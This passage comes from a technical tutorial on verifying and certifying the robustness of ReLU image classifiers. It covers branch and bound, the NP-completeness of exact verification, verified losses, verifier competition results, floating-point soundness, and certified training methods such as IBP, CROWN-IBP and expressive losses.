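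More generally, suppose a hidden unit has an interval of half-width r and enters the two logits with weights p and q. Bounding the logits separately adds (|p| + |q|) × r to the half-width of the margin's interval, while bounding their difference directly adds |p − q| × r. The direct bound is never wider, and it is strictly narrower whenever the weights have the same sign. It also takes almost no extra computation, because the last layer is linear and one logit's weights can be subtracted from the other's before computing the bounds.

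### Branch and bound

Splitting the ball at x1 = x2 removes the approximation, because h2 is linear on each side of that line. The lower bound is then 0.6 on both sides, which is the exact worst-case margin found earlier by hand.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the input is certified.
2. If it isn't, evaluate the network at some promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. A margin of zero or less there is an adversarial example.
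3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input can have either sign and make two subproblems, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way. Drop it if its bound is positive, and split it again if not.

The input is certified when no subproblems are left. A verifier that only checks the sign would have stopped at the linear bound of 0.1, without splitting anything. Finding the exact margin would require continuing until no remaining bound is below the smallest margin found at an actual point.

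The bounding method also matters inside the subproblems. With h2 switched on, IBP still gives −0.4, because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. Splitting the range of x1 works better for IBP here. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, h1 is at least 1 and h2 is at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1. If x1 is between 1 and 1.5, h1 is at least 1.5 and h2 is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the two runs of IBP together certify the input, which one run could not do.

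Splitting the inputs suits networks with few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

Fixing a ReLU also restricts the inputs. In the first subproblem, for example, every point satisfies x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The example's bounds reach 0.6 without this constraint, but leaving it out usually gives a weaker bound. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including the constraint. Within that subproblem, subtracting a non-negative multiple of x1 − x2 from the margin cannot raise it, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier searches for the multiple that gives the highest bound.

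### Why exact verification is NP-complete

The number of subproblems can double with each ReLU that may switch. No known method avoids this growth on every network, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula, where the clauses have forms such as "a or b or not c". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found one.

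To turn a formula into a classifier, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a hidden unit that is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. For "a or b or not c", the unit is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which simplifies to ReLU(c − a − b). Each variable x also adds a penalty, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The true class's logit is the sum of all the clause units and penalties, and the only other class has logit zero.

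The margin is then never negative, and it is zero exactly where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Take the ball with its centre at 0.5 in every coordinate and an l-infinity epsilon of 0.5. The classifier is right at the centre, and the ball contains an error, in the form of a tie, exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. (The argument doesn't depend on how ties count. Multiplying the penalties by the number of clauses makes the smallest margin 0 for a formula with a solution and at least 1 for one without, so subtracting 0.5 from the margin turns the tie into a clear error.)

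This proves that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is also in NP, because fixing which ReLUs are on at an adversarial example makes the network linear, and a linear program can then quickly check whether any point with that pattern has a non-positive margin. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether the ball contains an adversarial example, and proving robustness means proving that it doesn't.

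*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems built on a similar encoding. The set uses 50 formulas that have solutions and 50 that don't, each with 2 to 100 variables. Because the right answers are known in advance, the set can expose bugs in verifiers.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a verifier may still decide most inputs that arise in practice, especially if training has left few ReLUs that can switch on or off within the ball.

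### From bounds to a verified loss

The bounds l_k also give the verified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This holds for cross-entropy and for any other loss that stays the same when a constant is added to every logit and doesn't decrease when a wrong class's logit increases.

To see why, take any point x' in the ball and write d_k for the true difference z_y − z_k there. Subtract z_y from every logit. The true class's logit becomes 0 and each rival's becomes −d_k, and the loss is unchanged. Now replace each −d_k with −l_k, one class at a time. Since l_k is at most d_k, each replacement raises a wrong logit or leaves it alone, so the loss never falls. Hence

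loss at x' ≤ loss computed with logit 0 for the true class and −l_k for each rival k

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x', so it is an upper bound on the loss at every point in the ball, including the worst one. For cross-entropy, this bound is ln(1 + Σ exp(−l_k)).

The example has only one rival, so each certified margin gives one verified loss:

| Method | Certified margin | Verified loss | Result |
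|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.4 | 0.913 | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 0.644 | Certified |
| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.6 | 0.437 | Certified, and exact |

The threshold ln 2, or 0.693, lies between the losses for IBP and the linear relaxation. With two classes, the verified loss is below ln 2 exactly when the bound is positive. With more classes, the signs of the individual bounds are more informative than the loss. For example, nine bounds of 0.5 certify an input with a verified loss of 1.865, whereas one bound of −0.1 and eight of 5 give a lower loss of 0.770 but don't certify it.

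Cross-entropy and the margin loss have both properties, but the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) from the earlier comparison of attacks does not. It ignores a common shift, but it can fall when a wrong logit rises. Suppose the true class leads its two rivals by 2 and 4 throughout the ball, so the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a verifier proves only that the leads are at least 2 and 2, putting these valid bounds into DLR gives −2/2 = −1, which is below the true loss.

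The verified loss supplies what the ln 2 bound on robust error was missing. An input without a certificate has at least one l_k of zero or less, so its verified loss is at least ln 2. Therefore

robust error ≤ share of inputs without a certificate ≤ average verified loss / ln 2

Counting the inputs that lack a certificate always gives a bound at least as good as the one from the average loss. The verified loss is more useful for training because a trainer can follow its gradient.

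### False negatives from loose bounds

An input without a certificate may still be robust. The number of such inputs can be large, and it depends on the network as well as the verifier. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to compute bounds for networks with one hidden layer. On an adversarially trained network, their bound was much tighter than two simpler bounds but still far from the attack's result. On a network trained to make the bound small, it was close to the attack's result.

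Maleki and Adibi compared two incomplete verifiers on an MNIST network. A semidefinite method certified 22% of the inputs, and running a faster linear-programming method first raised the total to 36%. At least 14% of the inputs were therefore false negatives for the semidefinite method alone. Its bounds should in principle be tighter, but its solver often failed to converge. A certificate from either method is valid, so combining them can only add certified inputs. Running the semidefinite method only on inputs that the faster one couldn't certify also cut the total time from 156 minutes to 72. Attacks showed that true robust accuracy was at most 48%, so up to 12% of the inputs could still be false negatives for the combination.

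### Timeouts and the reach of current verifiers

A complete verifier avoids false negatives only if it finishes. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of this table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest possible robust accuracy if the verifier reached a verdict on every image that didn't time out.

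| Network and l-infinity epsilon | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
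| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's, but the timeouts leave open which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts across all six rows took about 35 days of computing and ended without a result.

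In the 2025 verifier competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which borrows techniques from logic solvers, came second with 2,437. Kaulen and colleagues note that the leading verifiers are converging on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors and combined with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

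The 2026 problems include CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The organisers used an epsilon of 1/255 for the transformers and had to shrink the networks to make verification feasible.

The share of competition problems that a verifier solves isn't a certified accuracy, because the designers of several problem sets removed images that a basic linear relaxation could already certify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The remaining images test how well verifiers handle difficult cases, not how robust the networks are.

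### Rounding errors and wrong answers

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but most verifiers compute their bounds in floating point. Rounding could turn a true bound slightly below zero into a computed bound slightly above it, and the certificate would then be false. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say that its results are sound in floating point when it runs on a CPU. With other verifiers, it is safer to treat a bound within rounding error of zero as unknown. The bound of 0.1 in the example is far too large for rounding to matter.

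The network itself also runs in floating point, so its outputs can vary between machines. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples were errors on one machine and not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. These are the answers in the main track that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample:

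| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox is a special case because it estimates the output range from sampled points, and its developer acknowledges that its robustness claims aren't sound. For the others, the sharp rise shows how many results depended on differences too small to matter in most applications.

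A tolerance can also unfairly penalise a verifier for a correct proof, because a network may be robust under the original definition but not under the relaxed one. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the outputs with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses by no more than 10⁻⁴ on the outputs still earns points but no longer counts against a verifier that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the computation.

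Ordinary bugs can also produce false certificates, and most benchmarks rarely reveal them. If no attack succeeds on an input, nobody can contradict a verifier that wrongly certifies it. SoundnessBench therefore uses networks with planted counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. In the 2025 version, every problem had one, so any claimed proof of robustness probably meant the verifier had a bug. The scoring also discourages careless claims, since a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. The 2025 organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs of robustness along with their answers.

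## Training on a certified upper bound of the loss

An adversarially trained network can withstand strong attacks even when verifiers can prove almost nothing about its robustness. De Palma trained four networks against ten-step PGD and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack. He then ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images of each dataset, for up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and l-infinity epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
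|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

In the first row, the verifier certified six of 500 images. If AutoAttack's success rate is the same on those 500 as on the whole test set, about 360 of them have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. The 1.2% therefore reflects a failure to verify and doesn't show that these images have adversarial examples, though some may. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight on which 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts found no error at epsilon 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

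Adversarial training lowers the loss at individual points in the ball but does not directly limit how many ReLUs can switch on or off within it. The more of these unstable ReLUs a network has, the harder it is to verify. Certified training includes a verifier's upper bound in the loss, so gradient descent changes the network to reduce that bound.

### The first certified losses

The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer. Moving the input anywhere within an l-infinity ball of radius epsilon around its original value lowers the margin by at most epsilon times the largest l1 norm (sum of absolute values) of the margin's gradient in the ball. The input affects this gradient only by determining which hidden units are on. The method lets each unit be on, off or anywhere in between, independently of the others, and looks for the combination that gives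 the largest norm.

In the running example, let s1 and s2, each between 0 and 1, be how far the two units are on. The gradient of the margin is (s1 − s2, s1 + s2), whose l1 norm is at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 1.6 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, which happens to be the exact worst case.

Finding the largest norm is too hard with hundreds of units, so Raghunathan and colleagues relax the problem to a semidefinite program. Every choice of variables in the program's dual gives a valid bound, so they can update those variables along with the weights during training without solving the program. The training loss is an ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the bound for each pair of classes. On MNIST at epsilon 0.1, this gave a network with 95.8% clean accuracy and 65% certified accuracy.

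Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, extended certified training to deeper networks. They used a linear relaxation in which the lower line for each unstable ReLU is parallel to the chord. They then used the dual problem to compute a valid bound on a logit difference with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. Training directly minimises the verified loss computed from these bounds.

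Their MNIST network had 98.20% clean accuracy, 95.89% accuracy under PGD and 94.18% certified accuracy at epsilon 0.1. For the same architecture with ordinary training, the bound certified no examples. But the method needs an extra pass for every input coordinate and every unstable ReLU, so training took between 100 and 1,000 times as long as usual.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units, again at epsilon 0.1:

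| Network trained on | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear bound | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each bound works well only on the network trained with it. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the verifier and the training loss use different bounds. A complete verifier gives a fairer comparison when the networks are small enough.

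### The interval loss and its schedule

Gowal and colleagues used the cheapest bounds, those of IBP. Let z be the logits at the original input, and let ẑ(ε) be the worst-case logits, with the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. With ℓ for cross-entropy, the training loss is

L = κ × ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) × ℓ(ẑ(ε), y)

The first term is the clean loss and the second is the verified loss. In practice, Gowal and colleagues bound the logit differences directly, which gave a small but consistent improvement. In the running example, IBP's bound of −0.4 gives a verified loss of 0.913. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is (0.184 + 0.913)/2 = 0.548.

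The mixture L is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bounds in the example were exact, L would be (0.184 + 0.437)/2 = 0.310, below the worst-case loss of 0.437. But the clean loss is never negative, so the verified loss is at most L/(1 − κ). With κ = 1/2, the robust error is therefore at most twice the average training loss divided by ln 2.

During training, κ falls slowly from 1 (ordinary training) to 1/2, and epsilon rises slowly from 0 to its target. This target may be larger than the epsilon used for testing. For example, Gowal and colleagues report an MNIST network trained at 0.2 and tested at 0.1.

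They found it necessary to increase epsilon gradually, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose every layer has 512 inputs and the weights start as Gaussian noise with variance 2/512, a common choice. A linear layer then multiplies the half-width of an interval by about 25. If the interval is centred near zero, the following ReLU halves it. The half-width therefore grows nearly thirteenfold per layer, and five layers turn 8/255 into more than 10,000. With bounds that wide, the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights, which can leave the network unable to classify anything.

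With the schedule, certified accuracy rose from a previous best of 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at epsilon 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An epoch of training on a small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

The networks had adapted to the bound. This table compares what IBP alone could certify with the result from a complete verifier, which had ten minutes per image and a linear relaxation to fall back on:

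| Dataset and epsilon | Certified by IBP | Certified by the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

Replacing IBP with a verifier that needs far more computation raised certified accuracy by half a percentage point at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and by almost six points at 2/255, so the intervals were still noticeably loose at the smaller radius. That was the only setting where Wong and Kolter's approach gave better certified accuracy than IBP.

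Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, with an epsilon of 1/255. It had a certified accuracy of 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and a clean accuracy of 15.96%. An adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 48.48% and an accuracy of 29.97% under PGD, but its robustness was not certified.

### CROWN-IBP and shorter schedules

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses IBP for the ranges of the hidden neurons and a linear relaxation for the final logit differences. It computes the loss from a weighted average of two bounds:

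(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × linear bound

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In the running example, β = 1/2 gives 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.15. In the usual schedule, β falls from 1 to 0 as epsilon rises, so early training relies mainly on the linear bound and the final objective uses only IBP.

These schedules were long. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) takes its CIFAR-10 settings from the developers of IBP and CROWN-IBP, and they call for 2,000 epochs. The first 100 use ordinary training, and epsilon rises over the next 800.

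Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) cut this to 160 epochs in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They chose the initial weights so that intervals keep roughly the same width from layer to layer. In the calculation above, this makes the weights about thirteen times smaller, so that a linear layer doubles the width and the ReLU halves it. They also added batch normalisation after each layer and, while epsilon is rising, penalised intervals that widen through the network. De Palma still used their initialisation and regularisation in 2026.

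### Why looser bounds can train better networks

A tighter upper bound often doesn't give a better network, even though it is closer to the loss that the trainer wants to minimise. The clearest figures come from *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which compares several bounds by training the same small CIFAR-10 network with each. For CROWN-IBP, β was kept at 1 so that the linear bound was used throughout training. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy certified with the method's own bound and the second is the accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. True robust accuracy on the test images lies between them.

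| Epsilon | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Wong and Kolter's bound | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61–50.60% | 49.85–57.23% | 51.50–61.05% | 50.58–57.27% |
| 4/255 | 37.20–42.58% | 35.53–41.76% | 38.12–47.38% | 38.48–44.45% |
| 8/255 | 29.05–33.21% | 24.63–29.34% | 26.98–33.22% | 30.30–33.83% |
| 16/255 | 21.74–24.88% | 15.58–18.10% | 17.93–19.33% | 22.13–24.61% |

At 2/255, the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound is more robust than the IBP network, because its certified accuracy is higher than the IBP network's accuracy under attack. At 16/255 the order is reversed, and the IBP network's certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack of the networks trained with either tighter relaxation. At 8/255, the IBP network has higher certified accuracy than Wong and Kolter's, but their ranges from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack overlap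 and their accuracies under PGD are almost identical, so the IBP network is easier to certify but not necessarily more robust.

The advantage of loose bounds also depends on the norm. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that, for l2 balls on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's bound gave the best results of the relaxations they tried and the two IBP methods gave the worst. They measured accuracy on clean inputs and under AutoAttack, so the ranking doesn't depend on how easily a particular bound certifies each network.

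#### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunovic and colleagues, 2022) attributes the poor results of tight relaxations to the loss's discontinuity and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. A two-class classifier with one ReLU can show a discontinuity. Suppose its input x lies between −1 and 1 and its margin is 0.3 + ReLU(x + c), where c is trainable. For c near zero, the worst-case margin is 0.3, and IBP computes it exactly.

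For each unstable ReLU, CROWN-IBP uses a lower line with slope 1 if the upper end of the ReLU's input range is further from zero than the lower end, and slope 0 otherwise. At c = −0.01 the range is −1.01 to 0.99, so the slope is 0 and the bound is 0.3. At c = 0.01 the range is −0.99 to 1.01, so the slope is 1 and the bound is 0.3 − 0.99 = −0.69. The verified loss jumps from 0.554 to 1.097, although the network has hardly changed and its worst-case margin hasn't changed.

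Such jumps can't explain every case. With Wong and Kolter's lower line, the bound in the same example doesn't jump at c = 0 and is about −0.2 on both sides, yet their method also falls behind at large epsilon. Sensitivity to the weights is the more likely cause there. The slope of a chord is a ratio of two numbers that depend on all the earlier weights, and a deep network multiplies many such slopes together. An IBP bound contains no ratios and is continuous and piecewise linear in any single weight.

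#### The shape of the loss during training

Lee and colleagues measured these effects while training at 8/255. Early on, when epsilon was small, the loss was 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's bound, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 1.64 with IBP. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss. With the tighter bounds, the loss varied much more along the direction of each step during training, and successive gradients often pointed in quite different directions.

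They also prove an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change between steps. The limit depends partly on the slopes of the linear function that bounds the output, which are zero for IBP. This explains why IBP can have a smooth loss, but an upper limit can't prove that the other losses are rough, so that claim rests on the measurements.

The paper's own method is designed to produce both a tight bound and a smooth loss. It gives each unstable ReLU a random lower slope, then takes one gradient step on the slopes to tighten the final bound. This step tends to set many slopes to zero. Setting all of them to zero also made the loss smooth but loosened the bound and gave worse networks. In the table, the method's certified accuracy is higher than IBP's at every epsilon, most clearly at 2/255.

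The schedule for β may work for the same reason. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 26.66% with β fixed at 1 and 33.06% with β falling to 0, compared with 31.56% for Lee and colleagues' method. At 2/255, it certified 53.78% with the fixed β and only 47.74% with the falling one. These figures fit two explanations. Zhang and colleagues had credited the schedule with giving IBP a good starting point, while Lee and colleagues think it helps by introducing a smoother objective before the network has overfitted to small perturbations.

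#### How a network becomes tight under IBP

Smoothness explains why IBP is easy to optimise, but not how its loose bounds end up nearly exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) study this in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, using a quantity they call propagation tightness. Propagation tightness is the width of the smallest box containing the network's true outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box. In the running example, the true margin ranges from 0.6 to 2.6 and IBP's bounds are −0.4 and 2.6, so the margin's tightness is 2/3.

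For two linear layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, the true half-widths of the outputs are |W2 W1|r, but IBP gives |W2||W1|r. The ratio is 1 only if, for each input and output, the contributions through different hidden units never have opposite signs. In the running example, x1 raises the margin through h1 and lowers it through h2. When both units are on, the effects cancel exactly, but IBP adds their sizes.

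Training on IBP therefore favours weights that don't cancel. That makes the network easy to certify, but it also rules out functions that depend on cancellation, such as comparing a pixel with its neighbour. This may explain why IBP networks have low clean accuracy, particularly when epsilon is large and loose intervals have a larger effect.

### Smoothing the loss

If tight relaxations fail because they are hard to optimise, a better optimiser should rescue them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ by its average over random changes to them:

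smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + σu), with u drawn from a standard Gaussian

The average is smooth even where L jumps. In the one-ReLU example at c = 0.01, the ordinary gradient of the CROWN-IBP loss is −0.67, so gradient descent would raise c, although the loss is about half as large at c = −0.01. With σ = 0.1, some of the random changes cross the jump, and the gradient of the smoothed loss is about +1.8, so descent lowers c towards the better bound.

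Smoothing slows training because estimating the average requires evaluating the loss at several nearby sets of weights for each update, using a relaxation that is already slower than IBP. A large σ blurs differences in the loss that matter, while a small σ requires many samples to detect a jump. Certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the final weights without noise.

Lee and colleagues provide some independent support, since they improved on IBP with a bound that was both tight and smooth. Optimisation is clearly part of the obstacle, but speed still matters. De Palma describes IBP as the method of choice for bounds inside a training loss and tighter relaxations as the usual choice for verification afterwards.

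### The cost in clean and robust accuracy

Certified training can produce a network that is less accurate and less robust than one trained against attacks. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with the best of four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, for both l-infinity and l2 balls. Adversarial training had higher clean accuracy, by up to 2 points on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on TinyImageNet. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was also higher, by up to 6, 15 and 20 points respectively, except on MNIST with an l-infinity epsilon of 0.1, where the best certified method did better.

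Gowal and colleagues found another apparent exception. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with IBP had higher accuracy under PGD than adversarially trained networks from the same set of architectures. But they note that the best adversarially trained network then known reached 47.0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 39.9% for their large IBP network.

AutoAttack may overestimate robust accuracy more for a network trained against similar attacks than for a certified one. De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoid this problem in another set of experiments, although they designed it to study how the shape of the perturbation set affects the gap. They drew a few random directions at right angles to one another and let the adversary move the input by at most epsilon along any one of them. Searching along each line finds the worst case, so a stronger attack or a better verifier could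 not change the result. They trained both kinds of network for this restricted adversary, using Wong and Kolter's bound for the certified ones.

On artificial data whose two classes lay on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, the certified networks were up to 25 points worse in clean accuracy and up to 45 points worse in true robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gaps reached 15 points in clean accuracy and 5 in robust accuracy. Both gaps grew as the adversary had more directions to choose from, which made it more likely that one of those directions pointed towards the other class. In further experiments with full l2 balls, which relied on AutoAttack, the gaps also grew with epsilon and, on the spheres, as the two classes moved closer together.

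All these changes also increased the number of unstable ReLUs during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the relaxed region then crosses the best decision boundary, so the loss penalises the network for points that no permitted perturbation can reach. They acknowledge that they can't test this directly, because they can't change the number of unstable ReLUs alone. The exact results cover only one relaxation and an adversary much weaker than one that can use the full perturbation ball. For ordinary l-infinity balls on photographs, the adversarially trained networks are probably more robust, but this is unproven.

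## Combining attack losses with certified bounds

Adversarial training produces accurate networks that verifiers can hardly certify, while training on IBP bounds produces networks that are easy to certify but much less accurate. A loss that combines an attack with certified bounds lets the trainer choose a compromise between accuracy and ease of certification. Among ordinary ReLU networks, such losses now give the best certified accuracies for l-infinity perturbations.

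### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if one parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture as follows:

- At α = 0, the loss equals the adversarial loss.
- At α = 1, it equals the verified loss.
- In between, it changes continuously and never falls as α rises.

The loss therefore lies between the adversarial and the verified loss at every α. The worst-case loss lies between them too, so for any input some α matches it exactly. That α differs from input to input, and finding it would be as hard as verifying the network.

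The mixture that Gowal and colleagues used for IBP training isn't expressive. It combines the verified loss with the loss at the original input, so no weighting of the two gives the adversarial loss.

### Four ways to mix

Let a_k be the true class's lead over class k at the point the attack found, and let l_k be the lower bound IBP proves for that lead over the whole ball. The attack's point is in the ball, so l_k is at most a_k. L_adv and L_ver denote the adversarial and verified losses.

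CC-IBP, where CC stands for "convex combination", mixes the leads and then computes the cross-entropy:

L_CC = ln(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α) × a_k + α × l_k])), summing over all k other than y

MTL-IBP mixes the two losses. The name comes from multi-task learning, with resistance to attacks and ease of verification as the two tasks:

L_MTL = (1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_ver

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents:

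L_Exp = L_adv^(1 − α) × L_ver^α

De Palma and colleagues introduced these three partly to show how simple an expressive loss can be. They also proved that an older method, SABR, is expressive. Müller, Eckert and colleagues proposed SABR in 2023. It computes bounds over a small box near the attack's point instead of over the whole ball:

1. Run an attack over the whole ball.
2. Move the attack's point towards the original input, just far enough for a box of half-width α × ε around it to fit inside the ball.
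3. Run IBP on that box.
4. Compute the cross-entropy from the resulting bounds.

At α = 0 the box shrinks to the attack's point, and at α = 1 it fills the ball. Each box contains the boxes for all smaller values of α, so the bounds can only get lower as α rises. A small box helps because IBP's error grows with the width of the input intervals and the depth of the network.

In the running example, the attack reaches the worst corner, (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.6. IBP proves only that the margin is at least −0.4. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages these two margins to get 0.1, so its loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.1)) = 0.644. MTL-IBP averages the losses at the two margins, 0.437 and 0.913, to get 0.675. Exp-IBP multiplies the same two losses and takes the square root, which gives 0.632.

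For SABR with α = 0.5, the box has half-width 0.25 and is centred at (0.75, 0.75), so x1 and x2 each range from 0.5 to 1. Over this box, h1 is at least 1 and h2 is at most 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the loss is again 0.644.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.437 | 0.485 | 0.675 | 0.913 |
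| Exp-IBP | 0.437 | 0.471 | 0.632 | 0.913 |
| SABR | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.644 | 0.913 |

CC-IBP and SABR agree at every α in this example because the upper limit on h2 grows in proportion to the box. In a deeper network they generally differ, since more ReLUs become unstable as the box grows.

TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits the network into two parts and runs IBP through the first to get a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the worst-case input to the second part. PGD may miss the worst point, and this underestimate partly offsets the overestimate from the loose box. Moving the split layer by layer from the output to the input changes the method from pure IBP to a pure attack. TAPS takes a lot of computation because it attacks the second part once for every class. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole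 ball.

### Why MTL-IBP gives the higher loss

At the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses. CC-IBP takes the cross-entropy of averaged leads, while MTL-IBP averages the cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is convex in the leads, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Exp-IBP uses a weighted geometric mean, which can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights that MTL-IBP uses.

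The differences can be much larger than in the running example. Suppose there are three classes, and at the attack's point the true class leads its rivals by 1 and 10. IBP proves bounds of 1 and −10, so its bound for the second rival is extremely loose. With α = 0.5, the losses are 0.862 for CC-IBP, 1.770 for Exp-IBP and 5.157 for MTL-IBP. CC-IBP offsets the loose bound with the large lead at the attack's point. In MTL-IBP, the loose bound supplies nearly all the loss, so training concentrates on tightening it, even though the attack found that class far behind. (This example also puts CC-IBP below Exp-IBP, the reverse of the order in the table. With only two classes, Exp-IBP is never the higher of the two.)

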